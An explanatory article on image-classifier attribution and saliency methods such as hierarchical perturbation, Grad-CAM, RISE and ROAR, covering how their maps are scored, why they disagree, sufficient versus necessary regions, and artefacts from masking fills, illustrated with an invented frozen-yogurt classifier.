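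In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM marked the cat for the cat class and the dog for the dog class. Guided backpropagation, a modified version of the plain gradient, gave nearly identical maps for both classes. Similar maps for frozen yogurt and ice cream in the yogurt picture therefore suggest shared features only if the method can produce different maps for different classes.

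### Hierarchical perturbation

The "use_hipe" option in Leap Labs' package probably refers to hierarchical perturbation, or HiPe, which Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021) introduced at the University of St Andrews in *Believe The HiPe*. Jessica Cooper is also Jessica Rumbelow, the founder of Leap Labs. The university's repository lists *Model agnostic interpretability* (2024), a doctoral thesis that introduces HiPe, under Rumbelow, and its research portal lists the same thesis, with the same abstract and date, under Cooper. The profile *Jessica Rumbelow* by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, names Rumbelow as the head of Leap Laboratories and mentions a prize-winning poster called "Hierarchical Perturbation".

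HiPe is a form of occlusion that starts with large blocks and looks closer only where they matter.

1. Divide the picture into a coarse grid. The number of cells per side is the base-two logarithm of the picture's shorter side in pixels, rounded up, which gives 8 for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.
2. Hide a block of 2 by 2 cells by filling it with its own average colour, and run the classifier. Neighbouring blocks overlap by half, so the first round has 49 blocks, each 56 pixels wide.
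3. Add the fall in the class's score to every pixel of the block. If the score rose, add nothing.
4. After the last block, calculate the mid-range of the map, which is the value halfway between its lowest and its highest.
5. Keep only the areas that reach the mid-range, halve the cell size, and repeat there. Stop when the blocks reach a minimum size or no area passes.

HiPe is fast because it uses the mid-range of the scores as its threshold. If one small spot scores far above everything else, it raises the mid-range, and the program drops almost the whole picture after the first round. An average would rise much less, so the program would keep more blocks. Rumbelow later compared HiPe to "a thresholded binary search" when explaining its use on text prompts, and said the amount of computation is hard to predict because it depends on how much of the input matters. HiPe saves the most computation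 when the input is large and only a few parts matter.

We can try the method on the invented classifier for the class "waffles", leaving out the overlap. Suppose the swirl and the berries fill the top half of the picture, and the cup and the table the bottom half. Hiding the top half lowers the waffle logit by 3, and hiding the bottom half changes nothing. The mid-range is 1.5, so only the top half goes on to the second round, where hiding the swirl changes nothing and hiding the berries lowers the logit by 3 again. Adding up the drops from both rounds gives 6 for the berries, 3 for the swirl, and 0 for the cup and the table.

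The berries correctly get the highest value. But the swirl gets half as much, although it has no effect on the waffle logit, because it shared a block with the berries in the first round. On a photograph, the same addition can leave a pale halo around the region that matters, which readers could mistake for weak evidence.

Cooper and colleagues also point out that HiPe hides one place at a time, so it cannot detect two distant features whose joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. If a picture has an oven on one side and a microwave on the other, hiding either might barely change the score for "kitchen", while hiding both would lower it sharply. Mask optimisation can detect such pairs, and so can RISE if it uses enough masks.

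### Scoring the maps

To compare methods, researchers need a way to score a map. In the pointing game, they take the single highest point of the map and check whether it lies within the outline or box that a person has drawn around the object. The score is the share of hits:

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two scores that need no human-drawn regions. For the deletion score, a program removes pixels from most to least important and plots the class probability against the share of pixels removed. The score is the area under that curve. Lower is better, because a good map makes the probability fall sharply early on. For the insertion score, the program starts with a heavily blurred picture and restores pixels in the same order, and a larger area is better.

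In the invented classifier, deletion gives a better, lower score to the right order. If the program removes the swirl, the berries, the cup and then the table, the probability of frozen yogurt falls from 98.2% to 84.4%, 72.7% and 49.5%, then stays at 49.5%, and the area under the curve is 0.70. In the reverse order, the probability stays at 98.2% after the first removal, then falls to 95.2%, 88.1% and 49.5%, and the area is 0.89.

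In 2021, Cooper and colleagues used both kinds of score on a ResNet-50 network and two public photo collections. The table gives some of their results for VOC07, a collection with labelled objects such as birds, cars and bottles.

| Method | Access it needs | Pointing game | Seconds per picture | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and gradients | 90.4% | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
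| RISE | Outputs only | 88.9% | 23.61 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Extremal perturbation | Gradients | 86.3% | 53.5 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| HiPe | Outputs only | 85.6% | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Plain gradient | Gradients | 72.3% | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

HiPe was about 25 times as fast as RISE and 56 times as fast as extremal perturbation, the mask search with a fixed area. Its pointing accuracy was about three points lower than RISE's and one point lower than extremal perturbation's. That is a good trade for anyone who can see only a classifier's outputs, but someone with access to the network had little reason to choose HiPe, since Grad-CAM was thirty times as fast as HiPe and more accurate. Cooper and colleagues measured the times on one graphics card but took the other methods' pointing accuracies from earlier papers, so differences of a point or two mean little.

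HiPe had the highest insertion score on the second collection, COCO, by 0.01, and tied with Grad-CAM on VOC07. Its deletion scores were mediocre. Cooper and colleagues expected HiPe to do well on these measures because it builds its maps by altering the picture much as the measures do, so the insertion result is less impressive.

They also object to the pointing game because it rewards a map for matching what a person would consider important. If a classifier recognises fridges partly by the microwave next to them, a map that marks the microwave is right about the classifier but counts as a miss. Similarly, an accurate map of the faulty tank classifier from Jamil's video would mark the sky and score zero, while a map that marked the tank would score a hit and hide the fault. The game is a reasonable test only if the classifier already uses the features people expect, and people usually make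 a map to find out whether it does.

Rumbelow later made a similar point about another method, that it is easy to develop methods whose results look sensible to people but miss something strange the model is doing.

### One fork, nine maps

Cooper and colleagues also show the maps that nine methods produced for one picture and the class "fork". HiPe, Grad-CAM and contrastive excitation backpropagation marked the fork, but the other six, including RISE, extremal perturbation and the plain gradient, did not. Cooper and colleagues suspect that RISE and extremal perturbation missed the fork because it was small and their settings limit how small a region they can mark.

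The picture was chosen because the maps differed so much, so it doesn't show how often maps disagree to this extent. It also doesn't show which maps were right. The classifier might have based its "fork" score on a plate or a table setting, in which case the maps that missed the fork could have been the better ones.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied the problem more systematically in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Hardly any minded that the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales. They considered two explanations to disagree if the top features were different, the features were in a different order, or a feature counted for the prediction in one explanation and against it in the other.

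Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the k most important features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

In tests on images with a ResNet-18 network, some methods agreed closely and others hardly at all. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Both methods hide whole segments of the picture and fit a simple linear formula to the classifier's answers, so their agreement is not surprising. The correlation was only 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the plain gradient over noisy copies of the picture. This comparison ranked single pixels rather than segments, and knowing one ranking gave practically no help in guessing the other. The two maps could still mark roughly the same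 area while ordering thousands of pixels differently.

They then showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, this time for a model that predicts reoffending from seven facts about a person, and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

### Why correct calculations can disagree

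One reason for disagreement is that the methods answer different questions. Suppose that the invented classifier's waffle logit were −3 + 3 · min(1, b + c), so that the berries or the cup alone would be enough for the full score. With everything visible, the methods give these values:

| Method | What it measures | Berries | Cup | Swirl, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Fall in the logit when only this region disappears | 0 | 0 | 0 |
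| Plain gradient | Slope of the logit at the full picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the rise from an empty picture | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| RISE | Mean logit with this region visible, minus the overall mean | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Every number in the table is correct, yet two of the maps are blank and the other two mark the berries and the cup. HiPe would also return a blank map for the layout used above, because hiding the top half leaves the cup visible and hiding the bottom half leaves the berries visible. If the berries and the cup shared a block, HiPe would record the full fall of 3. A user who discarded the maps in the minority would learn nothing about the classifier, which is the same in every row.

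The choice of baseline can also cause disagreement. Integrated gradients measures differences from a baseline image, so two programs that run it can produce different maps if one starts from black and the other from grey. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) traces some misreadings to the choice of baseline value and others to how people draw the maps.

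Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it seems. Occlusion and the plain gradient agree completely in the table, but both fail to mark anything that supports waffles.

### Vision transformers

Most of these methods were developed when nearly all image classifiers were convolutional networks. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and use a mechanism called attention to combine information from all of them. Methods that need only the classifier's outputs still run without changes, but Grad-CAM relies on feature maps whose cells correspond to places in the picture, and attention can weaken that correspondence.

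Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 methods on the same 1,000 photographs with one convolutional network and seven transformers, some of which also contain convolutions. They ranked the methods by pointing-game score for each network. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.35, so the best method for one network is a poor guide to the best for another.

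Grad-CAM did well on some networks and badly on others. It scored 0.98 on the convolutional ResNet-50 and 1.00 on the transformer Swin-B, but only 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, which uses a simplified form of attention called linear attention. A random point would have scored about 0.6, because the boxes around the objects cover more than half of the average picture. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the low score to linear attention, which lets every cell of the last layer draw on the whole picture. They found that activity in that layer was spread much more evenly than in the last layer of Swin-B.

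The high scores may also be misleading. The pointing game scores only the highest point of a map, so almost any map that peaks near the centre counts as a hit. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured how much of each map's total weight lay within the exact outline of the object, where a random map would score 0.18. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM scored 1.00 in the pointing game but 0.51 on this measure, and no method scored above 0.60 on any network. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM tied at 0.58 with VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the picture.

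Occlusion and RISE need only a network's outputs, but their pointing scores still varied across networks, from 0.66 to 0.96 for Occlusion and from 0.68 to 0.92 for RISE. Of the methods that ran on all eight networks, only RISE produced maps that changed little on every network after small changes to the picture.

The networks also differ in size, from about 9 million to 88 million weights, so the benchmark cannot separate the effects of network design and size. It includes neither HiPe nor mask optimisation, and Jamil does not name the network behind the yogurt maps, so a viewer cannot use these rankings to judge how far to trust those maps.

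## Is the highlighted region enough for the label, or needed for it?

An isolation map marks the parts of a picture that a classifier uses as support for a class, but "uses" can mean two things. A region may be enough for the label, so that the classifier still assigns that label when everything else is hidden. Or the classifier may need the region, so that hiding only that region changes the label.

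Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define both meanings exactly. Write label(S) for the class that the classifier ranks first when only region S is visible, and P for the whole picture. Then

- S is sufficient if label(S) = label(P)
- S is necessary if label(P without S) ≠ label(P)

In both cases S must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of S passes the same test. Otherwise, the whole image would always count as a sufficient region. Researchers who work with formal proofs call the two kinds of region abductive and contrastive explanations. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) applies the same definitions to concepts instead of pixels.

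In the invented yogurt classifier, the swirl is sufficient but not necessary. With only the swirl visible, the classifier predicts frozen yogurt, with logits of 6 for frozen yogurt, 4 for ice cream and −3 for waffles. With only the swirl hidden, it still predicts frozen yogurt, at 84.4%. The berries alone are also sufficient, with logits of 2 for frozen yogurt, 1 for ice cream and 0 for waffles. The cup alone is sufficient too. Frozen yogurt loses its lead only when the swirl, berries and cup are all hidden, which leaves it tied with ice cream.

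The berries alone give frozen yogurt a probability of only 67%, so they would fail a test that required a high probability as well as the right label. Across three real networks, the sufficient regions found by Kelly and Chockler's program ReX covered about 4% of the picture on average. Regions that were both sufficient and necessary, and also reproduced the full picture's probability, covered about 53%. In one photograph of a washbasin, the whole picture gave the label a probability of 60%. The sufficient region gave it only 4%, which can still be the highest probability when there are a thousand classes.

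A sufficient region can lose the label when more of the picture appears. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a small set of pixels was enough for "ladybug", but adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to "eft", a young newt. The classifier labeled the whole photograph "ladybug".

### The swirl or the shop sign

Suppose the yogurt picture also contains a shop sign. One classifier gives frozen yogurt a score of 6 if the swirl or the sign is visible, and 0 if neither is. Another gives it 6 if both are visible, and 0 otherwise. The preservation search maximises the score minus a size penalty of 2 per visible region, and the deletion search minimises the score plus the same penalty per hidden region. The table shows the results of both searches for each classifier, with the best values in bold.

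| Visible | "Or": score | "Or": preservation | "Or": deletion | "And": score | "And": preservation | "And": deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swirl and sign | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 | **2** | 6 |
| Swirl | 6 | **4** | 8 | 0 | −2 | **2** |
| Sign | 6 | **4** | 8 | 0 | −2 | **2** |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | **4** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

For the "or" classifier, preservation keeps either the swirl or the sign. Both do equally well under the formula, so which one appears on the map depends on the starting mask or a random shift. Deletion hides both. Sliding occlusion hides only one region at a time, so it finds nothing, as with the interchangeable berries and cup in the previous section.

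For the "and" classifier, preservation keeps both regions, while deletion hides only one, and the choice of which one is again arbitrary. Hiding one region at a time now works well, because hiding either one drops the score from 6 to 0.

A preservation map of the "or" classifier could therefore show only the swirl. That would look reassuring, even though the classifier would also label a picture of the sign alone frozen yogurt. A deletion map of the "and" classifier could also leave out the sign. Running both searches distinguishes the two cases, because both regions appear on the preservation map if the classifier needs both, and on the deletion map if either is enough. Leap Labs does not document which search its engine performs, so it is unclear from Jamil's map alone whether the swirl was enough for the label or needed for it.

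### Overinterpretation

Some classifiers keep their label when very little of the image remains. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) looked for sufficient input subsets. These are minimal sets of pixels that keep the predicted class's probability above a threshold when an average colour replaces all other pixels. They ran the search on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes.

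1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Remove the pixel whose loss lowers that probability least.
3. Repeat until no pixels remain.
4. Put the pixels back in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the probability reaches the threshold.

A 32 by 32 pixel image requires about half a million runs of the classifier. ImageNet's larger photographs would require billions, so for those Carter and colleagues used the gradient to choose many pixels to remove at once.

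On CIFAR-10, fewer than 5% of the pixels were enough, on average, for a probability of 99%. A ResNet18 network classified 95.2% of test pictures correctly when given the whole picture and 94.8% when given only the best 5% of each one. With a random 5%, it did no better than guessing. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network needed about 9% of the pixels to reach a probability of 90%. Many of these pixels lay outside the object. For a pizza they traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were pieces of sky.

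Four people tried to classify 100 of the CIFAR-10 pictures from the same 5% of pixels. They got 19.2% right on average, compared with about 94% for people who see whole pictures and 10% for guessing. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of a picture that mean nothing to a person.

Carter and colleagues place much of the blame on the datasets. To test this, they trained new networks on only the selected 5% of each training picture. A new ResNet18 classified 95.0% of the test pictures correctly from their selected pixels, compared with 51.3% for a network trained and tested on random pixels. They conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns found across the dataset, and that any network trained for accuracy may learn them. Averaging several networks or randomly dropping pixels led to larger sufficient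 subsets, but Carter and colleagues do not consider either method a substitute for better training data.

This argument has a gap because the selection procedure depended on the first network's prediction, so the positions of the surviving pixels may reveal the label even if their colours do not. A new network could learn to predict the label from those positions even if the original photographs contained no such shortcut. One of Carter and colleagues' results is consistent with this. When they gave one ResNet18's selected pixels to a second ResNet18, trained on whole pictures from a different random start, its accuracy was only 25.8%.

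A more general objection is that a picture with 95% of its pixels replaced is unlike any real image. The classifier must still choose a class, and its choice may be weak evidence of what it relies on in an ordinary photograph. Retraining does not answer this objection, because the altered pictures are not unusual for networks trained on them. It can show that the remaining pixels identify the class, but not that the original network depended on them when it had the whole picture.

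Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, acknowledge that almost every masked picture their search creates is unnatural in this way. Across the 15 networks they compared, the average sufficient region ranged from 5% of the picture for the largest ConvNeXt and EVA models to 25% for an Inception model. They suggest that the very small regions may be a sign of overfitting, and that the large ones may mean a network copes badly with masked pictures. The size of a region therefore depends on both how much evidence a network needs and how well it tolerates masking.

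Carter and colleagues found smaller sufficient subsets for misclassified pictures than for correctly classified ones, whereas Kelly and colleagues found regions that were larger by about 2.6% of the picture. The two groups used different networks and different tests. Carter and colleagues required a fixed probability, while Kelly and colleagues required only the same label. So far, the size of the region is not a reliable sign that the label is wrong.

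### Several sufficient regions in one picture

The "or" case is common in real networks. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) includes a picture with three minimal sufficient regions for the same label. It also proves that deciding whether another region exists is computationally hard in general, so a practical program can list several regions but is not guaranteed to find them all.

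Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, counted such regions in 5,000 ImageNet pictures. They divided each picture into 49 patches, hid patches by blurring them, and searched for minimal sets of visible patches that kept at least 90% of the label's original probability. They then removed patches from each set one at a time and counted the smaller sets that still kept at least half of the original probability.

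| Network | Kind | Sufficient regions per picture | Patches per region | Smaller sets that keep half the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional, older training | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 | Convolutional, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional, with design ideas from transformers | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
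| DeiT-S, distilled | Transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Jiang and colleagues call a network disjunctive if it can rely on any one of several small regions, and compositional if it builds its answer from many parts, so that losing one lowers the probability only a little. They describe most convolutional networks as disjunctive, but ConvNeXt and ordinary transformers as compositional. The invented yogurt classifier is closer to compositional because it adds up contributions.

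The number of regions does not support this division very well, since the older ResNet50 has fewer regions than Swin-T. The last column separates the networks much more clearly. Region size explains part of that difference, because a region of eight patches contains 254 smaller sets and a region of six contains only 62. But ConvNeXt scores high even though its regions are small on average.

The cause seems to be normalisation, the step that rescales the numbers inside a network, more than the choice between convolution and attention. Layer normalisation rescales all the channels of a layer together, while batch normalisation rescales each channel separately. Switching from layer to batch normalisation cut the count in the last column from 3,090 to 673 in a ConvNeXt variant and from 4,276 to 943 in a Swin variant. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few strong channels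 dominate the prediction.

Kelly and colleagues object to the 90% threshold because it does not require the class to stay in first place. If the whole picture gives a class 40%, a region passes at 36%, even if another class now has 60%. The threshold can also reject a region that keeps the label. In the invented classifier, the swirl alone reaches 88.1%, just short of the required 88.4% (90% of the original probability), so the sufficient regions become the swirl with the berries and the swirl with the cup.

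Showing people more than one sufficient region can help them predict a classifier's output. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a study in which people predicted how a network would classify partly covered pictures that each had several sufficient regions. Their accuracy averaged 57% and rose to 86% when they saw a diagram of the different regions and of what happened when patches were missing. Single heat maps, including those from Grad-CAM, made no significant difference.

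### Measuring how regions interact

A single number can distinguish the "or" and "and" classifiers. For two regions A and B, the interaction is

score(A and B) − score(A) − score(B) + score(neither)

The "and" classifier gives 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6, and the "or" classifier gives 6 − 6 − 6 + 0 = −6. The result is 0 if the contributions add up. A positive value means the regions contribute more together than the sum of their separate contributions, and a negative value means one can partly or wholly replace the other.

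*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) looks for interactions between the pixels of a photograph. Starting from an important pixel i, it calculates the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j for every other pixel j, which measures how much changing one pixel alters the other's effect on the logit. It collects the pixels for which this derivative exceeds 0.5, up to 2,000 per group on ImageNet, and builds five groups. It uses Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects, to favour pixels within the same outline. It then scores each group as a whole by following a path from a baseline image, much as integrated gradients does.

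As printed, the rule detects only positive interactions. If s and g measure how visible the swirl and the sign are, a smooth "and" classifier outputs 6sg, whose mixed derivative is 6. A smooth "or" classifier outputs 6(s + g − sg), whose mixed derivative is −6, which is below the threshold. The method would therefore miss the case where a sign can replace the yogurt.

To test the maps, Mehrotra and colleagues replaced the most important pixels with noisy estimates from their surroundings and measured how far accuracy fell. H-Sets scored higher than integrated gradients on all four networks, by 0.03 to 0.31 on ImageNet and by 0.02 to 0.05 on a collection of bird photographs. Its smallest lead on ImageNet was on ResNet101, where it scored 0.26 against 0.23. Without the object outlines it scored only 0.18 there, so the interactions alone would not have given it the lead. Mehrotra and colleagues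 say the method would have to be substantially adapted for vision transformers.

### Regions with a guarantee

The searches described so far test a region with only one or a few fills. A formal method instead tries to prove that the region is sufficient however the other pixels vary within set limits. It uses a verifier, a program that analyzes all the outputs a network can produce for a range of inputs. The basic procedure, which *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) also uses, starts with every pixel fixed and goes through them one at a time, freeing a pixel if the verifier can prove that the label will not change. The pixels that stay fixed form the explanation.

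Freeing many pixels at once would be faster, but a group of pixels can change the label even if each one passes the test alone. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) call such features "individually irrelevant yet jointly critical", and the swirl and the sign are an example. Their program therefore calculates an upper limit on the combined effect of a group of pixels, and frees the group only if an effect of that size could not change the label.

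For a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits, the full procedure left an average of 114 of 784 pixels fixed and took 34 seconds. An earlier method, VeriX+, left 160 and took 57 seconds. Both methods find minimal regions, meaning no single pixel can be dropped, but a different region might be smaller. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

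Verifying explanations is still difficult for larger networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) tested a seven-layer network on three CIFAR-10 pictures. The standard procedure took about seven hours per picture and left 731 of the 1,024 pixels fixed. It found no change that altered the label, so many of those pixels may be in the explanation only because the verifier ran out of time. The paper's method therefore separates pixels where the verifier finds a change that alters the label from pixels it cannot resolve. This method took under two hours and returned 467 pixels of the first kind and 266 of the second.

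Carter and colleagues needed fewer than 5% of the pixels on the same collection, while the formal method needed 71%. The networks differ, and so does the meaning of "sufficient". Carter and colleagues replaced the other pixels with one colour and checked the network's prediction. The formal method had to prove that changing the other pixels by up to about 6% of the brightness range, in any combination, would not change the label. That guarantee does not cover removing those pixels altogether, and a set of pixels that passes Carter and colleagues' test may lose the label when a few others are restored, as happened with the ladybug.

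## What does the classifier see where the picture has been hidden?

A mask can only replace pixels, so the classifier still receives a complete picture, part of which is fill. When the score changes, the cause may be the missing region or the fill. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* that nobody can tell which it was if the altered picture is unlike the training pictures.

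Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, describe a freight car that a classifier recognised with 83% probability. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered this to 39%. Covering parts of the background with grey patches, with the car still visible, lowered it to 0.3%. Taken at face value, these results would mean the background mattered more to the prediction than the car.

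In the invented yogurt classifier, a hidden region contributes zero to the logit, but no real fill guarantees this. Suppose every flat grey patch lowers the frozen yogurt logit by 2. Hiding the swirl, the berries, the cup and the table one at a time then lowers it by 7, 3, 3 and 2, when the true contributions are 5, 1, 1 and 0. The table seems to support frozen yogurt, and the berries seem to matter almost half as much as the swirl. Someone who knew that the table was irrelevant could subtract its 2 from the other values. With a real photograph, nobody knows in advance which regions are irrelevant, and the patch's effect may vary with its position.

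### What each fill tests

| Fill | Question it answers | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour, such as black or grey | How does the score change if this region becomes a flat patch? | The patch has its own colour and outline |
| Noise | How does it change if the region becomes random speckle? | Sharp contrasts can disturb the classifier |
| Blur | Does the classifier need the fine detail? | Colour and rough shape remain |
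| Local mean (the region's own average colour) | Does it need anything here besides the average colour? | Little changes if the region was already uniform |
| Generated infill | What if something else plausible were here? | The infill may bring the same thing back |

In the yogurt picture, blur would leave a soft white mound where the swirl was, and the local mean would leave a flat white patch with the swirl's outline. If the classifier still labels either as yogurt, the map will understate the swirl's importance. The fill has even more influence in a preservation search, because it covers most of the picture. If a search for "waffles" covers everything but the berries with flat brown, the classifier's input is berries on a brown surface, which resembles a waffle more than the original picture did.

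Agarwal and Nguyen cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs and filled the hole in four ways to measure how much evidence each fill removes. The Inception v3 classifier had labelled 92.3% of the original pictures correctly. It still gave the right label to 26.4% of the pictures filled with blur, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with generated infill and 4.4% with noise. In another test, they blurred 2,000 entire pictures, and the correct class still had an average probability of 32%.

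Lower accuracy in the bird test is not always better. Noise may lower accuracy by disrupting the classifier as well as by hiding the bird. Some of the 8.9% for infill may be legitimate, since the background can be evidence for the species.

Covert and colleagues argue for a single standard. The program should average the classifier's output over everything that could fill the gap, weighted by how likely each filling is given the visible part:

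F(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Here S is the visible region, x_S is its content, and f is the classifier's output. They argue that only this average is consistent with the usual rules of probability. A single infilled picture is at best one of the samples in that average.

This standard can give little credit to a feature that the classifier uses. Suppose that nine in ten pictures with this swirl, these berries and this table also have a cup. With the cup hidden, the average frozen yogurt logit is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 7 = 7.9. The cup gets a credit of only 0.1, although it adds 1 in the classifier's formula, because the rest of the picture makes a cup likely.

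### Marks in the sky

A search that chooses where to put the fill may create new patterns with it. For example, one of Fong and Vedaldi's masks put marks in the sky instead of hiding a pole. That mask came from a search that used a constant colour to lower the scores of the five most probable classes. The swirls on the cup came from a search that applied constant colour, noise and blur together. Fong and Vedaldi found that constant colour and noise produce such artefacts more easily than blur, because they can create sharp contrasts.

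Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues repeat the pole example in their review of methods for brain scans. They describe the marks as artefacts that artificially degrade the network's performance, and list them as one of two drawbacks of optimised masks. The other is the number of settings to choose. The error could be harder to notice on a brain scan, because an irrelevant patch of tissue is less obvious than empty sky.

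In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) define an artefact as an edge that the masked picture has and the original lacks, which makes artefacts measurable. Their method, ShearletX, breaks the picture into small oriented strokes of different sizes and weakens the ones the classifier does not need, instead of masking pixels. They prove that, in an idealised continuous image, this cannot create a new edge.

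### Are responses to unnatural pictures evidence?

The marks in the sky did lower the score, and a model's response to an unnatural picture is still a fact about the model. Fong and Vedaldi accept that artefacts "explain part of the network behavior", but they aim to describe the network "under normal operating conditions", in which such pictures almost never occur.

Two versions of the invented classifier, one that subtracts 2 for a grey patch and one that does not, give identical scores to every photograph without grey patches, yet their occlusion maps differ. The penalty is part of the first version, but it played no part in the 98.2% for frozen yogurt. It is relevant to how the classifier handles damaged or manipulated pictures, but it is a source of error when explaining why this photograph got its label.

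Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) warn in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that a dishonest developer could also exploit a model's behaviour on altered inputs to hide its use of race or gender.

### Retraining on the altered pictures

If filled pictures cause problems because they are unfamiliar, training on them should fix this. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea in a test of attribution methods called ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

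1. Make a map for every training and test picture, and rank the pixels.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train five new ResNet-50 networks from scratch on the altered training pictures, and measure their accuracy on the altered test pictures.

Removing the pixels that a map marks as important should lower accuracy more if the map is better. Hooker and colleagues first removed pixels at random. On ImageNet, the network classified 76.7% of the intact pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were replaced, but networks trained on such pictures reached 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the pictures being unfamiliar to the network, not from lost information.

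They ran the same test on Food-101, which has classes for frozen yogurt and waffles. The table gives accuracy after retraining with 90% of the pixels replaced.

| How the pixels were chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None replaced | 84.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 80.9% |
| Plain gradient | 78.4% |
| At random | 68.4% |
| VarGrad | 15.7% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (average of squared gradients over noisy copies) | 8.3% |

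Removing the pixels that the plain gradient or integrated gradients ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels did. The two methods at the bottom of the table lowered it far more, and Hooker and colleagues noticed that they seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels. A network can often infer a scattered pixel from its neighbours, so ROAR may partly reward maps for being compact. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in ROAR scores related to how blurry the maps are.

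Hooker and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. The retrained network is not the one the maps explain, and if the same information occurs in several places, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. The first limit disappears if the network in use has learned to handle missing parts of the input. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) describes such training for inputs made of tokens, such as pieces of text. Each input appears twice in its training batch, once intact and once with most of its tokens removed.

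### Leaving patches out

A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so hidden pixels have to be replaced with something. A vision transformer processes a set of patches, each tagged with its position, and a program can leave some out. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, blacking out patches of 16 by 16 pixels for a ResNet-50 and omitting the same patches for ViT-S, a transformer of similar size.

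When Jain and colleagues blacked out half of each picture at random, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. They call this distortion missingness bias. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the ResNet's new predictions mostly had little to do with the original label, even when they blacked out the least relevant patches first. The transformer usually kept its label or switched to a related one.

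The bias also affected the maps. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight different fill colours, and the regions it ranked highest for one colour matched those for another little more than randomly chosen regions would. The transformer's maps agreed perfectly, but only because hidden patches are left out of its input, so there is no fill colour to vary.

In a second, more informative test, Jain and colleagues removed the highest-ranked patches and checked how soon the prediction changed. The transformer's own LIME maps worked better than random maps or maps from other networks. For the ResNet, all the maps worked about equally well, including the random ones. Masks from Fong and Vedaldi's search, run with black fill, did no better than random either. The masks may still have been meaningful, because the test itself blacked out patches and the ResNet failed on almost any picture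 with black patches. After Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet with half the patches missing, its own LIME maps did best.

Part of the transformer's advantage comes from the network itself, since ViT-S was also much less affected by black patches than the ResNet. Jain and colleagues could not use omission in the mask search, because mask optimisation needs cells that can be partly visible and a patch is either included or left out.

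### Better infill and its problems

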